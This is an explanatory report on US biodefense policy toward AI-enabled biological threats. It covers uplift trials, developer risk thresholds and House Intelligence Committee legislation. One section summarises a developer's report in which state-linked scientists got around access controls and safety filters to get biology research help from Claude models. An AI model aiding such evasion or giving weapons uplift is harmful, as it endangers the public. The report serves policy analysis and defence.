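# US biodefense policy for AI-enabled biological threats and the role of the House Intelligence Committee

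## US biodefense and what AI changes

Biodefense means the measures a country takes to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Artificial intelligence (AI) may help someone create or spread a dangerous pathogen, but it may also help scientists notice an outbreak sooner or design a drug against it. Congress, the White House and federal agencies have responded to both possibilities with laws, orders, bills and budgets. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (the House Intelligence Committee) authorizes and oversees US intelligence activities, including work on foreign biological weapons.

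Russia and North Korea have active offensive biological weapons programs, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, and other states or terrorist groups may be secretly building their own. Natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and smaller biological crimes are also threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of mostly former officials and members of Congress, added AI to its list of technology priorities after a public meeting in June 2026.

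### The biodefense chain

The U.S. Code section *National biodefense strategy* requires the secretaries of defense, health and human services, homeland security, and agriculture to write a joint strategy that covers eight kinds of activity, from prevention to mitigation. Four of these are enough for most policy questions: prevention, detection, attribution and response.

Preventing an attack or accident requires keeping dangerous organisms, and the means of making them, away from people who would misuse or mishandle them. Prevention includes laboratory security, deterrence, and synthesis screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA or RNA check each order and customer. It also includes intelligence on foreign weapons programs, because a government is unlikely to stop a program it doesn't know about.

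Detection means recognizing that an outbreak has begun, and most of it is ordinary public health work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) watches for new diseases with thousands of partners at every level of government, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Attribution means finding out whether an outbreak was deliberate and who caused it. Response covers treatment, the distribution of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment) and the long recovery afterwards.

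A failure at an early stage of biodefense makes the later stages harder. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) opens with a fictional joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees into a biological attack on American cities. In the story, people and animals are ill for more than a month before anyone understands what has happened, and nine weeks after the attack the government still cannot say who was behind it. The chair summons the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of state and defense to explain the missed warnings, and the health, agriculture and homeland security secretaries to explain the slow detection and response. The story is advocacy, but it divides responsibilities much as the real government does.

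### Who does what

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense counts 15 federal departments, nine independent agencies and one independent institution with biodefense duties. State and local governments respond first in an emergency. Federal agencies generally step in when an outbreak overwhelms those governments or spreads across many jurisdictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024).

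HHS leads the federal public health and medical response and houses most of the agencies that bring a countermeasure into use. *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), from the department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), describes how they share the work. The National Institutes of Health funds basic research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) works with companies on later development and sometimes buys the product. The Food and Drug Administration regulates it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) plans how to use it, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores certain products for an emergency.

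The Department of Homeland Security works with intelligence agencies to judge which deliberate threats are plausible. According to ASPR, that judgment helps determine which threats the government develops countermeasures for, so an intelligence mistake could affect what the stockpile contains years later.

The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, handles deterrence and contributes to countermeasure research. Robert Kadlec, its assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defense, spoke at the launch of a framework for deterring biological weapons in March 2026 (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). The Department of Agriculture protects livestock and crops. The FBI investigates suspected biological crimes and checks the records of people who want to work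 with the most dangerous biological agents. The intelligence community, made up of 18 agencies and offices coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence, tracks foreign weapons programs and other emerging threats.

Only the White House can direct all of these bodies, because one department cannot give orders to another. Presidents have organized that job differently, and who should lead remains in dispute.

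### Two kinds of AI model

Debates about AI and biology often conflate two kinds of software. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large collections of text and other data and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers can also set them up as agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. Using them well usually takes some expertise.

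General-purpose models and biological AI models would help an attacker in different ways. A general-purpose model could help someone carry out difficult laboratory work, which weakens prevention because lack of skill has been one of the barriers to making a weapon. Researchers call this added ability uplift and have tried to measure it with experiments. A biological AI model could contribute a new design, which weakens prevention because screening tools may not recognize the sequence, and weakens detection because surveillance looks mainly for known diseases. Some evidence supports this concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening missed, and then patched the gap. It also describes a study, published in *Science*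 in August 2026, in which scientists used AI to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

An AI-generated design is still far from being a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone must make and test an AI-generated sequence before anyone knows whether it does anything, and that many designs may not work. This is one reason so much policy focuses on orders for DNA and laboratory equipment, where a digital design first becomes physical. The barrier could fall, because some laboratories already run experiments with little or no human participation. An AI agent connected to such a laboratory and to a biological AI model would combine abilities that policymakers have tended to treat separately.

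Defenders can use the same tools at every link. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, has proposed one AI-enabled central system to screen DNA orders, which would help prevention, and another to combine wastewater, genomic and clinical data to catch outbreaks early. For attribution, a model trained on genomes could look for signs that someone has engineered an organism. The case is perhaps clearest for response, because drug designers already use biological AI models. Pentagon researchers are also analyzing billions of variations on antibodies to prepare for new forms of the coronavirus, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI wants to give officials a version of its GPT model adapted for biological defense, so the two kinds of model are not always clearly distinct.

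It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers have a significant advantage in biological incidents because they can try repeatedly while defenders must be ready for every threat, according to a report from the research organization RAND cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. That argument holds even without AI, so it doesn't settle whether AI widens or narrows the gap. The answer may depend on how quickly governments deploy the defensive tools.

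### Four tools of policy

The federal government's main ways to act on AI-enabled biological threats are statute, executive policy, spending and oversight. They differ in whom they bind and how long they last.

A statute is a law that Congress has enacted. It can bind private companies and individuals, carry penalties, and stay in force until Congress changes it or it expires. Pending bills and recommendations from commissions or think tanks are not legally binding.

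Executive policy includes presidential orders and memoranda, and policies that the White House and agencies write under existing law. It is quicker to make than a statute and easier to undo. In 2018 President Trump signed a memorandum that named the health secretary as the federal lead for biodefense, according to a White House fact sheet from the time. In 2022 President Biden signed one that put coordination under the National Security Advisor, HSToday reported. Trump later revoked a 2023 Biden order on AI that had called for stronger biological safeguards.

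Statutes give more permanence than this, but an office created by law can still lose its staff. In December 2022 Congress passed a law creating a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The second Trump administration removed all of the office's staff while the law remained in force, then revived the office as Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026.

The federal government can attach conditions to its funding. In November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on synthesis screening that requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Because this is executive policy enforced through funding, the purchasing rule does not apply to laboratories that take no federal funds.

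Congress uses oversight to find out whether agencies are doing what it told them to do. Committees hold hearings, demand reports and briefings, and ask GAO to investigate. The biodefense strategy law required GAO to review the strategy. Until March 2025, it also required the four secretaries to give yearly briefings on the strategy to the House committees on armed services, energy and commerce, homeland security, and agriculture. The law did not require briefings for the intelligence committees or entitle them to receive the strategy. The House Intelligence Committee instead influences biodefense through the intelligence agencies it oversees.

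### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally handles a program in two steps. An authorization defines what an agency may do and can set a recommended or maximum amount of money. As Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, it does not provide the money, which comes from an appropriation. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require this separation, so Congress can still fund a program whose authorization has expired.

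The Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals prepare for emergencies, is an example of this. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, first passed in 2006, authorizes the program. Many of the act's provisions expired in September 2023, but Congress kept funding the program, appropriating $240 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on RFI for Reauthorization of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness*, compared with a peak of $520 million in 2003.

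A lapse still matters because some of the act's provisions grant legal powers that an appropriation does not necessarily renew, such as permission to reassign certain state and local staff during an emergency. In *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), U.S. Representative Lori Trahan said that the expiry had created uncertainty for health agencies and for the companies that make countermeasures. On November 24, 2026, she and Representative Neal Dunn introduced a bill to renew the act. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

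The House Intelligence Committee works on a yearly intelligence authorization bill, which can order an agency to study a biological threat, but the money for the work has to come through an appropriations act.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

Biosafety protects people and the environment from accidental exposure to biological agents, while biosecurity guards against their theft, misuse or deliberate release. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that no single federal law governs the two with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program. Other oversight is a mixture of narrower laws, guidance and self-governance. For example, according to GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), the manual that most shapes US laboratory practice is only advisory, and the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on engineered genetic material are compulsory only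 for institutions that receive the agency's funding for such research.

The Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must register, name the people who will have access and describe the work. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, and the FBI checks each person's records. A registered laboratory needs approval for every transfer and must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

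The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024, according to its annual report. Its staff carried out 196 inspections that year and suspended no registrations. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a category that includes a worker's possible exposure inside the building. None of the releases made anyone ill. The program takes these figures as a sign that most laboratories comply, although the figures depend partly on laboratories reporting their own mistakes.

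Civil penalties run up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, and criminal penalties include up to five years in prison, according to CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance*. Under separate criminal laws, developing or holding a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence, as a 2004 Congressional Research Service report notes. Certain people who possess a select agent unlawfully face up to ten years in prison, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. These laws do not set up any routine supervision of laboratories.

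The program regulates only the physical materials on its list. It does not cover training a biological AI model or asking a chat model for advice. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of November 2026, Congress had not enacted broad authority to regulate AI, either in general or in the biological sciences.

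## Evidence on how much AI helps an attacker

Most US policy on AI and biology assumes that models give an attacker some ability they would otherwise lack. Estimates of this uplift vary widely depending on how researchers measure it. Frontier models now outscore specialists on written biology tests, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with models were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and at least one major developer has since become less sure that it can rule out its newer models giving serious help.

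### How researchers measure uplift

The quickest method is a knowledge test, in which researchers ask a model difficult questions, such as how to fix a failed virology experiment, and compare its answers with those of experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes four such tests, and the OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on each. Earlier OpenAI models had also beaten the experts, so evaluators now learn little from another high score.

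Agentic tests give a model software tools and a task with many steps, such as writing code to run a laboratory robot. Leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of these tasks that major AI companies use. The scores exclude attempts that a model refused, so they measure what a model can do when it complies.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good that help is. They can notice errors that an automated test would miss. However, because they already know the subject, it is hard to tell how much the model would have helped a less skilled person.

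In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare the results. The control group normally has internet access, because an attacker would too. Anthropic used two uplift trials, along with red-teaming and automated tests, to assess its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

Estimates of how much an AI model helps an attacker depend on what the model is compared with. To estimate the risk that releasing its Beam model would add, the company Reflection compared it with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rather than with the internet. Novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 features that a workable plan would need. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the study was small and its result was not statistically significant.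 Even a large trial of this kind could find no added risk simply because the older model was already helpful.

### Trials with and without a model

Early trials mostly found no clear effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, neither of which found significant uplift. Two laboratory studies in 2025 had only eight and ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A trial of two 2025 Claude models gave the first sign of a change, with uplift ratios of 2.53 for the stronger model and 1.70 for the weaker one.

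*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

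Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This result provides no evidence that models helped and only weak evidence that they didn't. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

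Other results favored the models. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, more people in the model group reached the step. The planned analysis had too few successes to work with, so after the trial Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62, which would mean that they more than double it. Because this analysis was not planned, its result deserves less weight than a planned one.

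The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, participants with models thought less of them than they had in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

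Novices gained far more on work they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial with 57 novices in which access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this a 4.16-fold gain (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. This is still a large effect, and because the control group had internet access, it shows that the models helped novices beyond saving them time searching online.

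The one exception was a long virology task, on which the two groups scored about the same (0.58 without models and 0.53 with them). The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, so no one needed to find it. If they are right, models help novices partly by showing them where to look, and that advantage would shrink for anyone who already has the right paper.

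### What developers have concluded

Developers have tightened safeguards without waiting for proof that their models help attackers. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks for users, "High" for biological and chemical risk. The rating applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and described the decision as precautionary. The argument that models only provide information anyone could find by searching "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today," according to a reply quoted in Fortune (2025).

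Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 it treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and did not trigger the second threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult research problems. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria and another rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacterial virus scenario,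 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

These estimates suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but they aren't based on a comparison with experts who worked without it. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

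Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on the second threshold, but he complains that the company has not made clear what score would have triggered that threshold. He also doubts that this method would reveal a dangerous model in advance. His criticism seems fair, because if each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer with no fixed limit can always conclude that the newest one is acceptable.

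How much a model helps an attacker also depends on which version they can access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse

Trials measure what people can do with a model when researchers ask them to. Much of the evidence on what people do on their own initiative is in developers' private records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons development. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published this kind of evidence about its own platform.

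The first case began when a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military research institute to change how well a virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access from regions where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

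In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Safety filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined all of this work to some of its weakest ones. The company estimates that the uplift was limited, consisting mainly of clerical help with data analysis and study design.

The filters did less in the other three cases. In one, a more capable model, Claude Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application on viral immune evasion in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed it because the research focused on weakening a virus. In the last two cases, researchers in state-supported programs were studying or redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons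 with catastrophic potential, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules.

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic interprets the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern routinely get around its access controls to do research with both peaceful and military uses, not as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

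That narrower conclusion seems well supported, at least for the accounts Anthropic examined, but outsiders can't check the details because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic also concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. It already runs such a program, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

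### The skeptical case

Skeptics point out, as the Congressional Research Service does, that a digital design is unproven until someone makes and tests it. They also argue that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which people learn by practice and usually from a teacher, and that a model's instructions can't replace it. On this view, AI mostly removes a barrier that was already low, because the information was available anyway.

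The laboratory trial supports the argument about skill, at least for novices using models from 2025. About 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core tasks, with or without a model, even though Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials. The popularity of YouTube is also consistent with that argument, since people learn some physical techniques more easily by watching than by reading.

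In the same trial, however, more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which many people had assumed was hard to learn without a mentor. Hands-on skill may be a serious obstacle for some tasks and a minor one for others.

Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* reports that an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. This was a single procedure, and an attacker would still need a suitable robot and the right materials. Even so, the model did work that many novices in the trial had failed to do.

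The argument that designs need testing applies most strongly to untrained people. A trained team with a laboratory can test many candidates, and a model that helps it choose better ones would save time. The low feasibility scores for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that current models still choose poorly. The skeptics have good evidence against the claim that a chatbot lets almost anyone build a biological weapon, but much less evidence that AI gives little help to trained people.

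### Lone actors, groups and states

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that what people gain from AI depends on their training. People with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognize bad answers. Experts in a neighboring field can fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This pattern is plausible, but researchers have tested only parts of it. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, although nearly all their participants had very little experience.

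A lone actor without training has the most to learn, and the two large trials apply best to this kind of attacker. This attacker probably depends on public AI models and commercial suppliers, so safeguards on those models and screening of DNA orders could stop many attempts, even if neither works perfectly.

A small group can divide the work among, for example, someone with a biology degree, someone good at using AI models, and someone with money or access to a laboratory. AI may make the most difference to a group like this, because its members have enough skill to use good advice but not enough to do without it. The evidence is also thinnest for such groups, since the large laboratory trial tested novices working alone. Safeguards designed for novices may not be enough against them. Checks on who buys materials or requests access to advanced models become more important, as does ordinary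 investigative work by the FBI and intelligence agencies.

States already have scientists, laboratories and materials, so AI would mainly make an existing program faster or broader. Anthropic warned in August 2026 that frontier models could accelerate the offensive programs that US intelligence agencies believe several states maintain. A state can also hide its purpose better than an individual can. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A filter that screens conversations for harmful intent would not flag researchers who don't know they are working on weapons.

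Commercial DNA screening probably does little against a government that can make its own DNA. Restricting access to AI models may slow a state program, but the scientists in Anthropic's report regained access, and a state may be able to use other models. The main tools against state programs are therefore intelligence collection and deterrence, though AI developers' records may be a new source of information.

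### What the studies cannot show

Nobody can ethically run a trial in which people make a real weapon, so every study uses substitute tasks that leave out much of what an attack would require. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention, combine the separate tasks into one continuous process, produce a pathogen in quantity or spread it. These omissions make the tasks easier than an attack, but the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could spend years practicing.

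Uplift is also only one part of risk. If models doubled the ability of everyone who wanted to carry out a biological attack, the change in risk would depend on how many such people exist and how close they already were to succeeding. Trials with volunteers can't measure either. Developers see some real use of their models, but mainly on their own services, and they can't observe what someone does with a model on a private computer.

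The results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They note that errors in analyzing sequences were one of the main things that held participants back, and that newer tools make fewer of them. Reflection has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models, but such trials take months to run and publish. Developers will probably have replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

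## How the House Intelligence Committee acts on biological threats

Intelligence collection is one of the main tools against state weapons programs, and the House Intelligence Committee oversees the agencies that do it. The committee can press those agencies to study a threat, appoint officials and report to Congress. It has little authority over AI companies, DNA suppliers or health departments. Its public record on AI and biology is short: two panel discussions in 2024, a bill introduced the same year that died in committee, and several provisions in the intelligence law for fiscal year 2026. Much of its other work is secret, so it may have done more than the public record shows.

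### The yearly authorization bill

The committee's strongest tool is the Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly law that authorizes intelligence spending and sets duties for the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee writes its own version, and the two committees negotiate a single text. Congress often passes that text inside the larger defense authorization act. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026, for example, is one of eight divisions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

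An intelligence act can create or abolish offices, amend permanent law so that a duty continues after the fiscal year ends, and restrict what the agencies buy. Under the 2026 act, for example, they may normally buy products made with synthetic DNA only if the main production steps take place in the United States.

The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would cut off intelligence funding to any national laboratory that admits people from countries of concern such as Russia, China and Iran, according to the committee's announcement. These laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, and the 2026 act required the Director of National Intelligence to plan more partnerships with them to gain expertise in biotechnology. The restriction could therefore affect which biologists intelligence agencies can consult.

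### The classified annex

The public text of an intelligence authorization act contains few dollar amounts. Most are in the Schedule of Authorizations, which is part of the classified annex. The 2026 act publicly authorizes about $679 million for one account of the Director of National Intelligence, but the whole National Intelligence Program is more than a hundred times larger.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which it negotiated with the House Intelligence Committee, says that the schedule in the annex has the status of law and that the rest of the annex explains in detail what the committees want the agencies to do with the money. The statement directs the executive branch to comply with these instructions and with the unclassified ones in the committees' published reports.

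The schedule goes to the president and to both chambers' appropriations committees. The president then passes the relevant parts to the agencies. Any senator may also read the Senate committee's annex, subject to Senate rules, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). If the committees used an annex to move money toward spying on a foreign weapons laboratory, the public would probably not find out.

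### Reports, notices and hearings

Congress can require an agency to write a report by a certain date, which gives the committee information and forces the agency to assign someone to the question. Congress can also require a notice, which is shorter, when the agency has done something such as appointing an official. These requirements accumulate over the years, and both the 2026 act and the Senate's 2027 bill repeal some old ones.

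Agencies do not always comply. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2025 required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later the group did not exist, and the two committees complained that the intelligence community had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries." They then ordered the officials to set up the group within 30 days and brief the committees within 60. Because the committees usually respond to a missed deadline by setting a new one, agencies could delay a required study of a biological threat in the same way.

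Hearings and briefings let members question officials directly. The National Security Act of 1947 requires the executive branch to keep both intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, so many briefings take place without a formal hearing. The House Intelligence Committee can also issue subpoenas. It holds most of its meetings in private. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* explains that the committee usually writes and debates most of the yearly bill behind closed doors and then releases an unclassified version.

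In a public written statement for a closed committee meeting in June 2026, the intelligence community's inspector general, Christopher Fox, argued that a lack of law enforcement powers was holding back oversight. The July House bill would grant those powers, which the committee's chairman had already been seeking.

### What the committee cannot do

The House Intelligence Committee proposes laws, mostly about the intelligence agencies. These proposals need the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature. The committee cannot issue rules, and it does not provide money or direct intelligence operations. Other committees handle public health, commerce and research, so a bill to regulate AI developers or require DNA suppliers to screen their orders would normally start with one of them.

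The committee's members have carefully respected this boundary in their work on AI. Their 2026 bill would have required the National Security Agency to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced models from theft. The agency would have had to identify any level of security that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing AI, but the bill specified that this did not authorize any regulation or enforcement. In the final law, Congress replaced the playbook with a duty to publish security guidance, which the agency may develop with companies that volunteer to help.

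The committee can still influence private companies indirectly, through decisions that others make. An intelligence assessment that it requires might lead another committee to write a regulation, and an agency's warning to a DNA supplier might change how the supplier checks its customers.

### The 2024 public panels

The committee's most visible work on AI and biology was two public panel discussions in a series called "Beyond the SCIF." A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a secure room for reading and discussing classified material. Representative Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican who also chaired the House subcommittee on the coronavirus pandemic, led both discussions.

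The first took place in January 2024 with the Ronald Reagan Institute, a policy organization. Its speakers included Ken Wainstein, then head of intelligence at the Department of Homeland Security, and Michelle Rozo, vice chair of a national commission on biotechnology. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Wainstein called the danger of biological attacks by states, terrorist groups and individuals "very real" and argued that AI made such attacks easier for people without much training. Rozo was more concerned that a rival country could overtake the United States in combining AI and biotechnology, which would affect farming, energy and manufacturing as well as weapons.

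Roger Zakheim, the institute's Washington director, went beyond the evidence when he asserted that scientists had already shown that language models could write "cookbooks for novel agents." Written instructions do not guarantee success in a laboratory, as the novices in the large 2025 trial found.

The second panel, held in May 2024 with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, focused more on China. Anna Puglisi, the founder of a consulting firm, described how China had made biodefense a priority and built up its biotechnology in ways that left other countries dependent on it. Anthony Ruggiero of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, distinguished between countries that cooperate during an outbreak and countries that hide one. He thought the United States had not properly discussed how to treat each. Ken Staley of the data company Palantir was less alarmed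 by AI's novelty. He acknowledged that the threat of misuse was growing but pointed out that biological knowledge had been spreading for decades.

The Ronald Reagan Institute's *Beyond the SCIF* page advertised a discussion of "what concrete actions policymakers can take," and the House Intelligence Committee listed "steps Congress can take" among the subjects of the May panel. The committee's written accounts do not name any of these actions. The closest they come to a proposal is Wenstrup's statement that the goal should be faster detection, attribution and treatment, which is reasonable but does not specify what an agency should do differently.

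Public panels have no legal force, and the organizers choose who speaks. Palantir, which sells data software to federal health agencies, had a speaker at both events. However, panels let members hear from people without security clearances, including many biologists and AI researchers. Wenstrup said the panels were held because legislators wanted feedback from people who deal with the problem every day.

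### H.R. 8564

On May 23, 2024, Wenstrup and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill more specific than anything in the panel accounts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Elevating Biotechnology Threats Reporting Act* (2024), or H.R. 8564, would have required the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to submit separate reports by June 30, 2025.

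The bill would have required each report to describe any gaps that kept the agency from fully collecting and analyzing intelligence on biotechnology threats. The report would also have listed the formal channels through which the intelligence community shared such intelligence with other federal agencies, foreign governments, companies and universities, and assessed how the intelligence community consulted outside experts. The bill did not mention AI, although an agency could have treated AI-designed organisms as a biotechnology threat.

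The House referred the bill to the Intelligence Committee, where it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Wenstrup retired from Congress at the same time. The bill's death does not necessarily mean the committee rejected the idea, because members often put proposals into the yearly authorization bill instead. The 2026 act included several provisions on similar subjects, such as a plan for sharing intelligence on biotechnology threats, but there is no public evidence that they came from H.R. 8564.

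### From House bill to law

One provision of the House committee's bill that became law requires certain intelligence agencies to put a senior official in charge of biotechnology. In a large agency, weapons analysts, China specialists and scientists may all work on biology, and without a single person responsible for that work, Congress may not know whom to ask about it.

The provision began as section 404 of H.R. 5167, the House Intelligence Committee's fiscal year 2026 bill, which the committee explained in *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It became section 6611 of Public Law 119-60, the defense authorization act. Congress kept the deadlines but changed most of the rest.

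| | House bill, section 404 | Law, section 6611 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Eight: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the intelligence offices of the FBI and the departments of Energy, State and Homeland Security | Six: the same list without the State and Homeland Security offices |
| Official's role | Responsible for the agency's biotechnology activities | Responsible for coordinating those activities, as the head of the agency determines and directs them |
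| Deadline for the first appointment | 90 days after the act becomes law | The same |
| Deadline for notice to Congress | 15 days after the appointment | The same |
| Who receives the notice | The House and Senate intelligence committees | Those committees and both appropriations committees, plus both judiciary committees for the FBI's official |

The new wording makes the official weaker. An official who is responsible for an agency's biotechnology work can perhaps set priorities, but one who coordinates it under the direction of the agency's head may have to persuade other managers to cooperate. How much influence the official has in practice will depend a lot on the official's seniority and whether the agency's head cares about the subject.

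Dropping the Department of Homeland Security may matter more for biodefense, because the department's judgment of threats helps determine which medical countermeasures the government develops. Its intelligence office can still appoint a biotechnology official, but section 6611 does not require it to. The committees' joint explanatory statement gives no reason for removing either office or for changing the official's role.

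Sending the notices to the appropriations committees is probably an improvement, because the people who write the budget will know whom to question when an agency asks for money for biological work. The duty lasts beyond 2026 because section 6611 amends the National Security Act of 1947.

The 90-day deadline passed in March 2026. Section 6611 requires each agency to notify Congress of its appointment but does not require it to publish the official's name, so the public might not know whether an agency complied on time.

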